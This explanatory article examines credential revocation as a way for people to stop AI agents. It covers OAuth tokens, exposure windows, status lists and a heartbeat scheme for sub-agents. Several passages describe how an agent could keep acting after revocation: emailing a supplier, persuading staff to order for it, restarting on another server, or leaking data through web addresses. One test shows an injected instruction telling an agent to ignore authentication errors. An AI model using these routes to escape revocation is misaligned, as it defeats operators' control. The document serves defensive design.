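# Revoking the Credentials of AI Agents as a Means of Human Control

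## What an AI agent's credentials are and what revoking them does

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools and outside services. A person asks for a result, the model works out the steps, and the program around the model carries them out by sending requests to services such as databases, mail servers and payment services. Most of these services require a credential before they act. A credential is something the agent presents to prove its identity or its permission, such as a token, a key or a certificate.

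Revoking a credential or a grant of authority means declaring it invalid before it would have expired. This can help people control AI agents because the service blocks access from outside the agent. The operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent and is answerable for it) need not know why the agent is misbehaving or persuade it to stop. Revocation is therefore a possible means of operational control, which is the ability of people to halt, narrow or redirect a system while it is running. Its effectiveness depends on systems that engineers mostly designed for ordinary web applications.

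Suppose a company runs a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue and places orders through a payment service. It hands tasks such as comparing prices and following up on deliveries to sub-agents, which act on authority it passes to them. An office manager asks the agent to buy forty desk lamps for the third floor for less than $2,000.

### How the lamps get ordered

The purchasing agent gets its access through OAuth, a family of internet standards for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere. The published version is *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). Its planned replacement, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), was still a work in progress as of the September 2026 draft. Neither document is about AI, but *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) reports that the community around the Model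 Context Protocol, a widely adopted standard for connecting language models to tools, has converged on OAuth 2.1. It also says that outside services treat an agent as one more client application. South edited the paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, with support from WorkOS, a company that sells identity software.

Before OAuth, people usually let a program use their account by giving it their password. One drawback Hardt listed was that the owner could not cut off one program without cutting off all of them, because the only way to do it was to change the password. Separate tokens for each program let the owner withdraw access from one at a time, which was among the original reasons for having tokens.

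An order for lamps goes like this:

1. The operator registers the agent with the issuer, the party that grants credentials and can declare them invalid. Here the payment service runs its own issuer, though the two can be separate companies. The issuer records the agent's details under an identifier, say `purchasing-07`, and the agent's program gets a secret or a key with which it can prove to the issuer that it is the registered client.
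2. The company's finance manager, who controls the payment account, logs in at the issuer and approves the agent's request to place orders. The issuer sends a temporary code back to the agent's program. The manager's password never reaches the agent.
3. The program exchanges the code for two tokens. The access token is a string that represents the permission. It has a scope (here, placing orders) and a short life, say ten minutes. The refresh token might last for weeks, and its only use is to obtain new access tokens from the issuer. The program never sends it to the payment service.
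4. The agent's program attaches the access token to an order for forty lamps and sends both to the payment service. In this role the payment service is the relying service, the one that receives a credential and decides whether to allow the action.
5. The relying service checks that the token is genuine, that it is still in date and that its scope covers orders. If so, the payment goes through.
6. Some minutes later the access token expires. The service answers the next request with an invalid-token error, the program presents the refresh token to the issuer, and the issuer grants a new access token. No person takes part in this step, and it can repeat many times a day.

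In step 5, the relying service can check the token by sending it to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active and may add its scope, its expiry time and who approved it. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this procedure. Alternatively, the token itself can contain the permission and the expiry time under the issuer's digital signature, and the service can verify both without contacting anyone.

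Neither check covers what the agent is ordering. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a narrative review of 89 sources, points out that ordinary scopes do not express the task a person had in mind, the recipient or the chain of agents involved. The purchasing agent's token permits orders but does not specify forty lamps for less than $2,000, so an order for four hundred would pass the same check unless the payment service applies its own limit. Extensions to OAuth can attach structured details of a particular transaction, but Surapani and colleagues regard the problem of linking a plain-language request to an enforceable permission as unsolved.

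The agent will probably hold other credentials too. The catalogue belongs to the supplier, which has its own issuer and tokens, so nothing the payment service's issuer does to its own tokens affects the supplier's.

### API keys and certificates

Many services still use API keys, which are cruder than tokens. An API key is a fixed string that a service gives to a customer, whose programs attach it to every request. Like an ordinary access token, it is a bearer credential, so anyone who has the string can use it. But an API key has no refresh step and usually no early expiry date, and it tends to cover a whole account. Surapani and colleagues describe its revocation as manual and irregular, and add that the service receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a compromised one. If the company has pasted a single payment key into the purchasing agent, an invoicing script and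 a reporting tool, revoking the key stops all three, which is the same problem that shared passwords have.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a named holder. The holder proves its identity with the matching private key, which it never sends to anyone, so a thief can't use a copy of the certificate alone. As an alternative to static keys, South points to SPIFFE, a framework that automatically issues short-lived cryptographic identity documents to running programs and regularly replaces them. SPIFFE works where the issuer controls the infrastructure the agent runs on, so it is awkward to use between companies. Its documents also establish only who is calling, so a separate check is needed to decide whether the caller may, for example, make a purchase.

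Hardt and colleagues recommend that operators tie an access token to a key that only the legitimate sender holds, so that the token doesn't work for anyone else.

### Identifier, credential and authority

An AI agent's identifier, credential and authority are distinct, and an agent can easily have some of them without the others. They are easy to treat as one thing because an agent has all three when everything is in order.

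An identifier is a label that says which agent this is, and it grants no access by itself. The company's previous purchasing agent still appears by its identifier in last year's invoices, although it no longer has a credential or anyone's permission to buy anything. Hardt and colleagues say that a client identifier is not a secret, and they forbid issuers to accept it alone as proof of who is calling. South finds it weak even as a label, because some issuers let any program register itself automatically, and the resulting identifiers need not be traceable to a developer, an organisation or any other accountable party.

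The API key that three programs share would be a credential on its own if the company cut the account's spending limit to zero until January. The payment service would still recognise the key, but the key would not identify which program was calling, and none of them could buy anything with it.

Authority is permission to do certain things, given by someone entitled to give it. For example, a finance manager might decide that next year's purchasing agent may spend $5,000 a month. That authority exists as soon as the manager decides, before anyone has built the agent, registered it or issued it a token.

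An agent's credential does not always match its authority. Suppose the finance manager emails the office on Tuesday to say that the agent must stop buying, but nobody tells the issuer. The agent's authority has ended, but its token still works, so it keeps buying lamps. A relying service can't see what the finance manager has decided. It checks the credential as a stand-in for the authority, and people revoke the credential to make the two match again. Conversely, if the operator revokes a token because it may have leaked, the finance manager's approval can remain in place, and the agent needs only a new token. Surapani and colleagues describe a further mismatch, in which an agent holds a valid token but lacks the authority for the particular request it is making.

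### Revocation and its neighbours

People often also use "revoking" for several other events that reduce an agent's access, but these events differ in what they leave in place.

| Event | What changes | The purchasing agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | A date fixed at issue passes; nobody decides anything | Uses its refresh token and carries on |
| Narrowing | The issuer grants a smaller scope | Can look up past orders but not place new ones |
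| Suspension | The operator or issuer blocks the agent for now and keeps its registration | Can do nothing through that issuer until someone lifts the block |
| Revocation | The issuer marks a credential or grant invalid ahead of its date | Cannot validly use that credential, but may be able to get another |
| Deprovisioning | The operator has the registration removed, with every permission attached to it | Needs a new registration before it can do anything |

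The effect of revocation depends a good deal on which credential the issuer revokes. Under the relevant standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), issuers must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. When an issuer revokes a refresh token, it should also invalidate the access tokens based on the same approval, if it supports revoking access tokens. An issuer that revokes an access token may also revoke the matching refresh token, but doesn't have to. If it doesn't, the operator achieves about as much as by waiting ten minutes for the access token to expire, because the agent's program can use the refresh token to get a new access token and resume placing orders.

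This standard is an odd fit for stopping an agent, because the request it defines comes from the client, which here means the agent's own program, and the issuer must check that the token belongs to whoever is asking. Lodderstedt and colleagues had in mind a user who logs out or uninstalls an application. If the agent will not cooperate, an operator who holds its secret and a copy of the token can send the request in its place. Otherwise, people have to rely on the account's owner to withdraw the approval or on the issuer to invalidate the tokens on its own initiative. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge these two routes but do not specify them, and each issuer builds them in its own way.

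Revocation may also not last, because the agent's registration can survive it. OAuth has a mode for programs that connect under an arrangement made in advance, without a person approving each connection. The program proves its identity to the issuer with its own secret or key and receives an access token. If the purchasing agent works this way and the issuer revokes only the current token, the agent can immediately request another. South argues more generally that an agent identity that is only revoked may keep its registration and trust relationships, and so remain "a dormant but persistent threat".

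South's remedy is to deprovision the agent, which means permanently removing its registration and every permission attached to it. Companies already do something similar when an employee leaves, often through SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across many services. The company would delete the agent's central identity record and notify every connected service. Those services would remove the agent from their access lists, and someone would take over or shut down whatever it owned. The procedure is sensible, but it is more a recommendation than a description of common practice, because the SCIM record type for agents was an experimental draft when South wrote.

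Suspending an agent is a reversible step between revoking its token and deleting its identity. Surapani and colleagues propose a lifecycle with four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. The purchasing agent in the example is registered once the operator has entered it in the issuer's records, and active once it has permission to place orders. It is suspended if somebody notices strange orders and blocks it while they investigate, and retired when the company has finished with it for good. The separate states are meant to keep revocation distinct from deletion and to preserve the records of who did what.

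The same review lists many events that should trigger revocation. Some mark the end of the agent's work, such as a finished task or a cancelled workflow. Others are grounds for suspicion, such as an abnormal pattern of calls, signs of tampering with the agent's stored memory, or a detected injection (text that an outsider has planted in a web page or an email to hijack the agent). A suspicion may be wrong, and an operator who can only delete will hesitate longer than one who can suspend. However, Surapani and colleagues propose the four states in a literature review and do not test them in operation.

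The two papers differ somewhat on what should remain of a retired agent. South wants the agent and all its entitlements "irrevocably purged", while Surapani and colleagues want its records kept. These aims are probably compatible, since South also asks for complete audit trails. The agent's access has to be removed, but if an auditor asks in March who ordered four hundred lamps, the records must still show what `purchasing-07` was.

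### The moment of revocation

Suppose the agent has begun ordering lamps by the hundred, and the finance manager withdraws the approval on the issuer's website. The issuer immediately updates its records so that the approval and the tokens based on it are invalid. If the payment service sends the token to the issuer to be checked, the issuer replies, under Richer's standard, with a single field stating that the token is not active. Richer advises issuers to leave out the reason, so the service cannot tell a revoked token from an expired one. A service that verifies tokens without contacting the issuer may keep accepting the revoked token for a while.

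Nothing has changed yet inside the agent. Its program still stores both tokens unchanged, the model still has the order in its working text, and the sub-agents still have their assignments. The issuer need not notify the agent. Hardt and colleagues define no field for telling a client when its refresh token ends, reasoning that the client could only respond by restarting the approval process. The agent's first sign of the revocation is the same invalid-token error that the payment service returns every ten minutes. The program presents its refresh token as usual, and this time the issuer refuses that too. What the agent does next depends on how its developers built it and what else it can still reach.

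## Why withdrawing credentials could stop an agent, and what it leaves untouched

When the issuer refuses the purchasing agent's refresh token, the orders for lamps stop, and nobody has had to touch the agent. It is tempting to conclude that whoever can cancel an agent's credentials can stop the agent. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The agent needs access that other people control in order to do whatever they want to prevent.
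2. The services that provide this access refuse the agent promptly once someone withdraws its credential.
3. The withdrawal also reaches the agent's delegates (agents or programs acting on authority it passed to them) and its work in progress, such as messages and scheduled jobs it has already set going.
4. The agent has no other copy or credential with which to carry on.
5. Someone entitled to revoke the credential notices the problem in time and acts.

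The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. For example, if a sub-agent can still place orders, the lamps will keep coming even if the payment service promptly refused the main agent. If each premise held independently in 90 percent of cases, all five would hold in only about 59 percent. This figure is only an illustration, because the premises aren't really independent. When a premise fails, people may still be able to stop the agent, but they will need something besides revocation.

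Better protocols and better staffing can make the last four premises true more often. They help much less with the first, which depends on what the agent is doing and where it runs. The first premise has to be checked for each action rather than for agents in general, because an agent may need someone's permission to spend money but not to delete a file. Testing it requires listing the ways the agent could bring about the unwanted result and checking whether each one depends on someone who can refuse.

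### Where the proposal came from

The idea of controlling an AI agent by revoking its credentials goes back at least to OpenAI's 2023 white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. The paper discusses revocation under interruptibility, the ability to turn an agent off, which it describes as a crude but critical backstop. It says that companies that deploy agents might have to guarantee that users can always shut an agent down entirely or halt one category of its actions, for example by revoking its access to financial credentials.

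The same paper proposed that each running agent might have a unique identifier, like a business registration, traceable to an accountable person. A bank could demand the identifier before dealing with the agent. The main purpose was deterrence, since people are less likely to use an agent for fraud if others can trace it to them. But OpenAI also suggested that the identifier could include the data centre and chip the agent runs on, so that people could find the hardware and switch it off.

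OpenAI presented all this as an initial set of practices, and the paper acknowledges that criminals would have strong incentives to forge identifiers. It also says people might lose the ability to shut an agent down, either because it had copied its code to computers beyond their reach or because they depended on it too heavily, as they do on the electric grid.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the identifier in more detail. Each ID belongs to one instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session or one running agent, and can carry further information such as a record of past incidents. In one scenario, which the paper credits to Jonathan Zittrain, an agent that recommends films and products across many services begins to malfunction, spamming discussion forums and sending malformed requests to other services. Each forum could revoke the agent's API token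 and block its network address, but the agent could still go to services it had not used before, which could not tell that it was the same agent. With an ID, several services could report the same agent to the company running it, and the company could shut it down.

In this scenario, revocation is the existing remedy but falls short, and IDs are supposed to make up for that. Chan and colleagues concede that the company might not respond to the reports and that it is unclear how much damage such an agent would do. They recommend only limited experiments with IDs and think agents without one should still be able to use services.

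A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) classed IDs as a form of agent infrastructure, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents that shape how agents affect the world. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts, which make roads safer without changing the drivers, and training an AI model to driving lessons.

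The infrastructure that Chan and colleagues describe includes revocable certificates of a different kind from those in the previous section. They contain claims about an agent, such as which tools it can reach or how it handles sensitive data. Revoking one withdraws an assurance, but this restricts the agent only if other parties check the certificate and decide to avoid the agent. Chan and colleagues leave the question of when a certificate should lose its validity to further research. They add that IDs can be stolen and are useful only if other parties agree to recognise them. OAuth tokens already work without such an agreement, but each is specific to a service, so a token can't link an agent's activity across services or connect a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

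By 2026 much of this had become a general principle of traceable identity, which researchers, standards bodies and cloud companies were putting into practice. Under this principle, an agent has a unique identifier that others can verify, and its credentials are narrow in scope, limited in time and impossible for it to pass on. Other parties can then check which agent they are dealing with, investigators can attribute its actions, and people can intervene when it malfunctions. Google Cloud, for instance, ties an agent's credentials to the environment where it runs, so that they don't work elsewhere. Some agents, however, exist so briefly that a lasting credential makes little sense, and researchers still regarded the safe retirement of agents, including the revocation of their credentials, as unfinished work.

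### The case for refusing access from outside

The proposal's strength is that the payment service's own computers refuse the request, whether or not the agent cooperates. The finance manager doesn't need to know which computer the agent is running on. OpenAI wanted agents to be unable to halt or tamper with a user's attempt to shut them down. A refusal at the payment service comes close to achieving this without any change to the agent, if the agent has no administrative access to the issuer. By contrast, training an agent to accept shutdown helps only if the training has worked.

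The same method works on agents from different developers. This matters to Chan and colleagues, who doubt that changing individual AI systems will be enough when many different agents deal with one another and with the public. They argue that restricting an agent's interactions limits the harm it can do. This seems true only of harm that passes through the restricted interactions.

People can also narrow an agent's access instead of ending it, so that staff can still ask the purchasing agent which lamps are on the way. OpenAI says that shutting down a malfunctioning agent may do more harm than good if the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. In that case, someone could withdraw only the agent's access to money.

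The decision is also fairly easy to reverse. If the four hundred lamps turn out to be for a new building, the finance manager can approve the agent again the same afternoon.

OpenAI also suggested that agents could periodically time out until a person reviews and reauthorises them. The purchasing agent's program could then no longer renew its access token all day without anyone's involvement. The agent would lose access if people did nothing, which helps when nobody has noticed a problem. But the reviews would take people's time, and the timeouts would make the agent less useful.

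### The purchasing agent

The first premise looks strongest for the purchasing agent. It can't move the company's money without the payment service, which can reject its requests. If the unwanted result is a payment from the company's account, revoking the credentials blocks the agent's direct way of making it.

An agent whose payment token has been revoked could still get four hundred lamps delivered. Suppose the supplier has known the company for years and accepts orders by email, with payment due within thirty days. The agent can email the sales desk, and the supplier will send the lamps and an invoice. No payment token is needed until the invoice falls due, after the lamps have arrived. To prevent this, the company would also have to withdraw the agent's access to email or tell the supplier to ignore its orders.

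It can also be a problem if the company depends on the agent. If no one at the company still knows how to order supplies, revoking the agent's credentials also stops orders for toner and first-aid kits. The finance manager still has the power to revoke them, but using it now disrupts the company. This is a small version of the dependence that OpenAI feared.

### The coding agent

Suppose one of the company's developers runs a coding agent on her laptop. She is tired of approving every command, so she has given the agent full rights on the machine. It edits the company's ordering software and uploads its changes to a code repository that another firm hosts. Uploading requires a token, so revoking it protects the repository from further changes.

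The agent doesn't need a token to delete a week of unsaved work from the laptop, read the customer list in the next folder or start a program that uses up all the memory. The operating system checks which user is running a program, and the agent runs as the developer. These actions take place on the laptop itself, so nobody outside it can refuse them.

An important exception is when the model runs in an AI company's data centre, because the agent's program must then send that company a credential whenever it needs the model to decide on the next step. Revoking this credential cuts the program off from the model, whichever tools the agent was using. The same is true of the purchasing agent if its model runs remotely. The credential for the model may well be the most useful one to revoke, but programs that the coding agent has already started can keep running, and there is no such credential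 if the model runs on the laptop.

The developer has simpler options, such as ending the program or switching off the laptop. She can also prepare by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network, and sending its tool calls through a gateway, which allows or refuses each call. The agent then depends on access that she can withdraw. The sandbox has to limit both file and network access, because otherwise the agent might send private files over the network or change system files to remove the network restriction. OpenAI warned that the sandboxes available in 2023 might not contain highly capable agents.

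### The agent with its own server and wallet

The hardest case is an agent whose operator has downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs them on a rented server. This agent does not go through an AI company to use its model. It also has a cryptocurrency wallet, which it uses to pay for the server and anything else it needs.

The agent holds a private key for its digital currency. Its program signs each payment with the key, and the computers that maintain the currency's ledger accept the payment if the signature is valid and there is enough money. The key serves as a credential, but no issuer granted it and none can cancel it. Some digital currencies are run by a company that can freeze balances, but many are not. To stop the agent from spending those, someone has to get control of the key or convince sellers not to deal with the agent.

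The first premise is therefore false for the payments themselves, but it can still be true for what the agent buys if the seller requires an account or an ID. Chan and colleagues identify large financial transactions as a case where services could reasonably demand IDs. They don't work out how IDs would function for agents that users run themselves, on their own hardware or on rented machines. They suggest that a free, automated service could issue these IDs, much as Let's Encrypt issues certificates to websites. That would keep honest operators from losing access, but an operator with bad intentions has little reason to apply. The pressure to apply would have to come from services that turn away or slow down agents without an ID, and Chan and colleagues want those agents to keep some access.

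The agent also needs a computer, which in this case belongs to a hosting company. OpenAI proposed that more than one party should be able to turn an agent off, including the company that deploys it and the data-centre operator or chip owner. Here the agent's operator deploys it himself, so if he refuses to turn it off, the hosting company is the obvious party left. The company would need to know roughly what its customers are running, which OpenAI recognised as a danger to their privacy. Closing the hosting account stops the agent on that server, but an agent with money may be able to start a copy on another one.

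### What continues after revocation

An agent's program can keep running even when services refuse all its credentials. If the purchasing agent downloaded a confidential price list on Monday, withdrawing its access to the catalogue on Tuesday does not remove the list from its files. Some harm may need little more than computation. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that helps a hacker develop an exploit, a method of breaking into a system. The eventual victims never deal with the agent, so they cannot refuse it. Only someone who controls the model or the hardware could stop the agent's work.

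An agent can also keep using services that require no login, such as public web pages, search engines and contact forms. It can even send data out by including it in the address of a web page it requests, where the site's owner can see it. A site can block the agent's network address, but Chan and colleagues point out that such addresses can change and that several users may share one.

Chan and colleagues' alternative is a separate channel for agents, which a service could close in an emergency, such as a malicious text spreading from agent to agent, while people continued to use the ordinary site. But an agent that can operate a website made for people doesn't have to use the channel, and it can also write ordinary software to contact the service for it. Agents still had trouble with websites made for people in 2025, so Chan and colleagues thought it might be urgent to get them onto separate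 channels.

Finally, an agent can ask a person for help. OpenAI described an agent that is allowed to send emails but not to take a certain action, and gets around the restriction by convincing someone else to take it. In the lamp example, the agent might write to the office manager that the payment system is having trouble and ask him to order the remaining lamps himself. He would log in with his own credentials, and the payment service would correctly accept them. Chan and colleagues see a similar weakness in IDs, since someone with an ID can buy a product and pass it on to a party without one. They write that this is as hard to track or prevent as adults buying alcohol for minors.

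The company can reduce this risk by withdrawing the agent's email access at the same time as its payment access, or by following OpenAI's advice to let agents communicate with the outside world only through monitored channels. It should also tell its staff about the revocation, because the office manager is much less likely to order the lamps if he knows that the finance manager has just stopped the agent from ordering them.

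## How long a revoked credential keeps working

One email is enough to warn the office manager, but the payment service can keep accepting the agent's credential for anything from a fraction of a second to an hour or more, depending on how it checks tokens. This delay is the exposure window, the time between the decision to revoke and the last moment a service accepts the credential. The second premise holds only if the window is short.

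The exposure window runs from the decision to revoke a credential until the service starts refusing it. It includes the time someone spends finding the right page in an administration console, but not the time it took to notice the problem. If an agent starts over-ordering at 10:00, the finance manager decides to revoke its credential at 10:20, and the service starts refusing it at 10:25, the exposure window is five minutes, even though the agent was able to over-order for twenty-five.

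### Counting the calls

Suppose the issuer grants tokens that last 60 minutes, and the payment service checks only the signature and expiry time, without contacting another system. The finance manager revokes a token five minutes after the agent received it. The token doesn't change, so the service keeps accepting it for the remaining 55 minutes, or 3,300 seconds. At one call every two seconds, the agent can make 1,650 more calls. If tokens last only five minutes, the agent can make at most 150 calls after revocation. If a revoked token keeps working for 40 seconds, the agent can make 20.

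These figures are for one agent. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a coding assistant that has given 50 sub-agents access to a company's software. The main agent starts producing patches with security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. The sub-agents hold tokens that last an hour, so they go on uploading and installing the flawed code. At the same pace of one call every two seconds, the numbers look like this:

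| Remaining window | Calls by one agent | Calls by 50 sub-agents |
|---|---|---|
| 55 minutes | 1,650 | 82,500 |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 7,500 |
| 40 seconds | 20 | 1,000 |

The pace is realistic for an agent that runs its model before each call. In Deochake's tests, the model took 1.3 to 8.9 seconds per call. A script written by the agent to repeat one request could send requests much faster.

A single call can do more damage than many smaller ones. One call is enough to order four hundred lamps, and may be enough to delete a database. Cutting the time a revoked credential keeps working helps most against harm that builds up gradually, such as copying customer records one at a time. It does little about an action that is complete after the first request.

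### Asking the issuer each time

A revoked credential stops working soonest when the service checks the token with the issuer every time the agent presents it, using the introspection procedure from the first section. The delay is then roughly the time the service and the issuer take to exchange messages.

If services query the issuer on every call, a thousand agents each calling every two seconds would generate 500 queries a second. Richer therefore lets services save a reply and reuse it, while acknowledging that a revoked token can still work during that time. If the payment service reuses replies for 60 seconds and receives a reply that the token is valid just before the finance manager revokes it, the agent can keep using the token for almost a minute, enough for about 30 calls. The standard forbids services to reuse a reply after the token expires, and it allows highly sensitive services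 to turn off reuse altogether. A payment service could reasonably query the issuer about every new order and reuse replies when the agent is only looking up past orders.

If the issuer is down, the service can't check the token, so its developers must decide in advance whether to accept it. A service that fails open accepts the token, so a revoked agent can keep working until the token expires. One that fails closed refuses the token, along with those of every other customer's agents. The standard doesn't require services to fail open. Deochake writes that introspection fails open in this case, which may be true of many services.

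The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) does the same job for certificates. A program that has received a certificate sends its serial number to the issuer's status server, which returns a signed reply that the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. Programs can reuse the reply until it expires, often several days later. Deochake estimates an exposure window of hours to days under this method, which is plausible given how long the replies last.

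### Downloading a list

An issuer can also publish a certificate revocation list, which contains the serial numbers of certificates it has cancelled before their expiry dates. Services download the list from time to time and check each certificate against their own copy. If the payment service fetches a new list every morning, a revocation at noon has no effect there until the next day.

In May 2025, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a more compact format, the Bitstring Status List. The issuer assigns each credential a position in a long string of zeros and ones, and revokes the credential by changing its digit from 0 to 1. This also protects privacy, because each service downloads the whole string and the issuer can't tell which agent the service is checking. With introspection, the issuer receives a record of every use. Deochake estimates that a revoked credential on a status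 list keeps working for seconds to minutes, provided services can fetch new copies.

If a service keeps using its old copy of the status list during a network failure, credentials revoked after the last download keep working until the connection returns or they expire. If it rejects out-of-date lists, it has to refuse everyone once its copy is past its date. Deochake assumes services keep using the old copy, and so treats the time a revoked credential can keep working under status lists as unlimited during an outage.

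### What browsers did when the check failed

Web browsers have used OCSP and revocation lists for many years. A website's certificate lets the browser verify that it has reached the real site. If someone steals the site's private key, the issuer revokes the certificate, and browsers are then supposed to reject it.

For years, many browsers sent an OCSP query but accepted the certificate if no reply came. They did this because status servers sometimes failed, and requiring a reply would then have blocked every site with a certificate from the affected issuer. But a thief can exploit a stolen key only by intercepting visitors' connections, and someone who can do that can usually block the query too, so the check was little use against the attacks it was meant to stop.

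Google turned these queries off by default in Chrome in 2012 and began sending the browser a short list of important revocations instead. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest issuers, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025 but kept publishing revocation lists. The industry has also been shortening the life of certificates, so that a missed revocation matters for less time. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to lower the maximum lifetime of website certificates from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

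A browser's query passes through a network that the thief may control, but a payment service contacts the issuer directly, so the agent normally can't block the query. The query is more likely to fail because of an outage or overload. Hundreds of sub-agents could cause so many queries that the issuer starts turning them away. The payment service is still tempted to fail open, as browsers are, because its customers will complain if it refuses them all whenever an issuer has trouble.

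The lifetimes don't carry over at all. At one call every two seconds, 47 days is enough for about two million calls.

### Sending a notice

An issuer can notify services as soon as it revokes a credential, instead of waiting for them to check. The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets one organisation send another a stream of signed security messages. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines specific messages, such as notices that a session has ended or a credential has changed. If the payment service, the supplier and the mail provider all subscribe, the company can alert all three within seconds of the finance manager's decision.

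If the network fails and a revocation notice doesn't arrive, a service that relies on notices alone keeps accepting the token, because it can't distinguish a lost notice from no revocation. A service may also receive the notice and not enforce it. Notices therefore work best alongside a method that limits how long a revoked token can keep working, such as a short token life.

Companies have started to build products for AI agents on this framework. Help Net Security's *AppViewX targets shadow AI risks with agent discovery and runtime enforcement* (2026) describes a kill switch from AppViewX, which sells identity and certificate software. The switch ends an agent and its active sessions, and it can act automatically on Shared Signals messages from other companies' security tools. These messages could also prompt an earlier decision to revoke. This description of a vendor's new product is not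 evidence of how quickly the switch works in practice.

### Letting credentials lapse

An issuer can revoke credentials without notifying services by making them last only minutes and declining to renew them. A service checks the expiry time in the credential against its own clock, so it rejects an expired credential even when it can't reach the issuer. A revoked credential can keep working for no longer than its full lifetime, and for about half that on average if revocations come at random moments.

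According to Deochake, OAuth access tokens usually last 15 to 60 minutes and short-lived certificates last 5 to 15 minutes. The identity documents that SPIFFE issues to running programs typically last an hour.

Shorter token lifetimes mean more renewals. An agent with five-minute tokens needs 288 a day, and if the issuer is down for longer than five minutes, every agent that depends on it stops, even if nobody wanted to revoke its credentials. South also points out that a long task may outlast its original access token, so developers have to provide a safe way to renew it.

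Some products also set a minimum token life. Okta, which sells identity software, doesn't let customers set a life of less than five minutes for access tokens, including those for AI agents. The setting applies to every program that gets its tokens from the same issuing server, so shortening the life of the purchasing agent's tokens also shortens the life of the other programs' tokens. Okta plans to lower the minimum for agents.

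### A heartbeat from the parent agent

Deochake proposes a way to shorten the window to seconds without contacting the issuer. A sub-agent's credential works only with a recent heartbeat, a signed signal from the agent that created it. When that agent stops sending heartbeats, its sub-agents' credentials stop working.

Suppose the purchasing agent is the parent, and one of its children follows up on deliveries:

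1. The parent derives a key for the child from its own key material and gives it a credential that is tied to the parent's heartbeat key. The relying service saves the public half of the heartbeat key in advance.
2. The parent divides time into numbered periods of, say, ten seconds. In each period it signs a short message containing the period's number and sends it to its children.
3. When the child contacts the service, the service replies with a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat and returns both, along with its credential.
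4. The service works out the heartbeat's age from its own clock. It checks the parent's signature, the link between this child and this parent, and the child's signature. If all four checks succeed, it lets the request through.

The limit on the exposure window is:

window ≤ freshness limit + heartbeat interval + clock error

The freshness limit is how old a heartbeat can be before the service rejects it. Deochake recommends a heartbeat interval of 10 seconds. With a freshness limit of 30 seconds, a revoked credential can then keep working for up to 40 seconds if the clocks agree.

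The formula includes the interval because the service counts whole periods. For example, a heartbeat from the period that begins at 10:00:00 is valid for that period and the next three, until 10:00:40. If the operator stops the parent at 10:00:01, the children have 39 seconds left, compared with 31 seconds if the operator stops it at 10:00:09. The longest window in Deochake's measurements at these settings was 39.2 seconds.

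If the service's clock is five seconds behind, heartbeats look five seconds newer than they are, and a revoked credential can keep working for up to 45 seconds. With the clock 30 seconds behind, the measured window was 70 seconds. A clock that is ahead shortens the window, but if it is too far ahead, the service rejects even heartbeats that have just arrived.

A token that lasted 40 seconds would keep working after revocation for a similar time. But each sub-agent would need a new token from the issuer every 40 seconds, while a single heartbeat of about 168 bytes serves all of a parent's sub-agents. Sending heartbeats to a thousand sub-agents takes roughly 17 kilobytes a second.

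#### The tests

Deochake tried the scheme on software-engineering agents that used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The largest test had 49 agents in four levels: one root, three coordinators, fifteen workers and thirty sub-workers. After the root stopped, the other 48 agents all lost access within 16.0 seconds. The limit in this test was 20 seconds, under settings tighter than the recommended ones. A service has to check signatures for each level above the caller, so deeper trees require more checking.

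Another test compared heartbeats with ordinary hour-long tokens. Five workers were making calls when Deochake shut down the agent in charge. With ordinary tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds before the test ended, and their tokens would have worked for nearly an hour longer. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then stopped. The workers made about four calls a second in both cases, so the heartbeats didn't slow them down before cutting them off.

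In a third test, an injected instruction hijacked a worker agent, telling it to ignore all authentication errors and keep going. The worker kept trying, but all ten calls it made after the window had closed failed. A defence that only filtered the agent's inputs and outputs let twenty calls through. This supports refusing access from outside the agent, since the services still rejected the calls that the injection led it to make.

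Five tasks took 19,700 milliseconds in total with heartbeats and 19,561 without, an overhead of 0.71 percent. The overhead was small because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, and the cryptography adds only a few milliseconds per call.

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth. That figure is an hour divided by 40 seconds, so it applies to hour-long tokens that services don't check with the issuer. Compared with five-minute tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold. Introspection on every call is faster than the heartbeat scheme while the network is working. The heartbeat scheme is better when services can't reach the issuer, or when querying it on every call is impractical.

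#### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee fails if someone steals the parent's heartbeat key. The thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, and each service will accept them until the operator sends it a message to drop the key. Sending these messages requires a working network, which the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Deochake recommends keeping the key in secure hardware that never releases it.

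The operator also has to be able to stop the heartbeats. This is easy if the operator can shut down the parent agent, which Deochake assumes is possible when the parent misbehaves. An operator who can't shut it down needs control of something higher in the tree, such as the root that authorised the parent. Otherwise the parent can keep renewing its children's access.

The scheme seems weaker at cutting off a single child. The parent is supposed to leave that child out when it sends the next heartbeat, while its siblings carry on. However, all the children receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded child could get a copy from a sibling, and the service's four checks would not detect this. In one of the proposed delivery methods, agents routinely forward heartbeats to one another.

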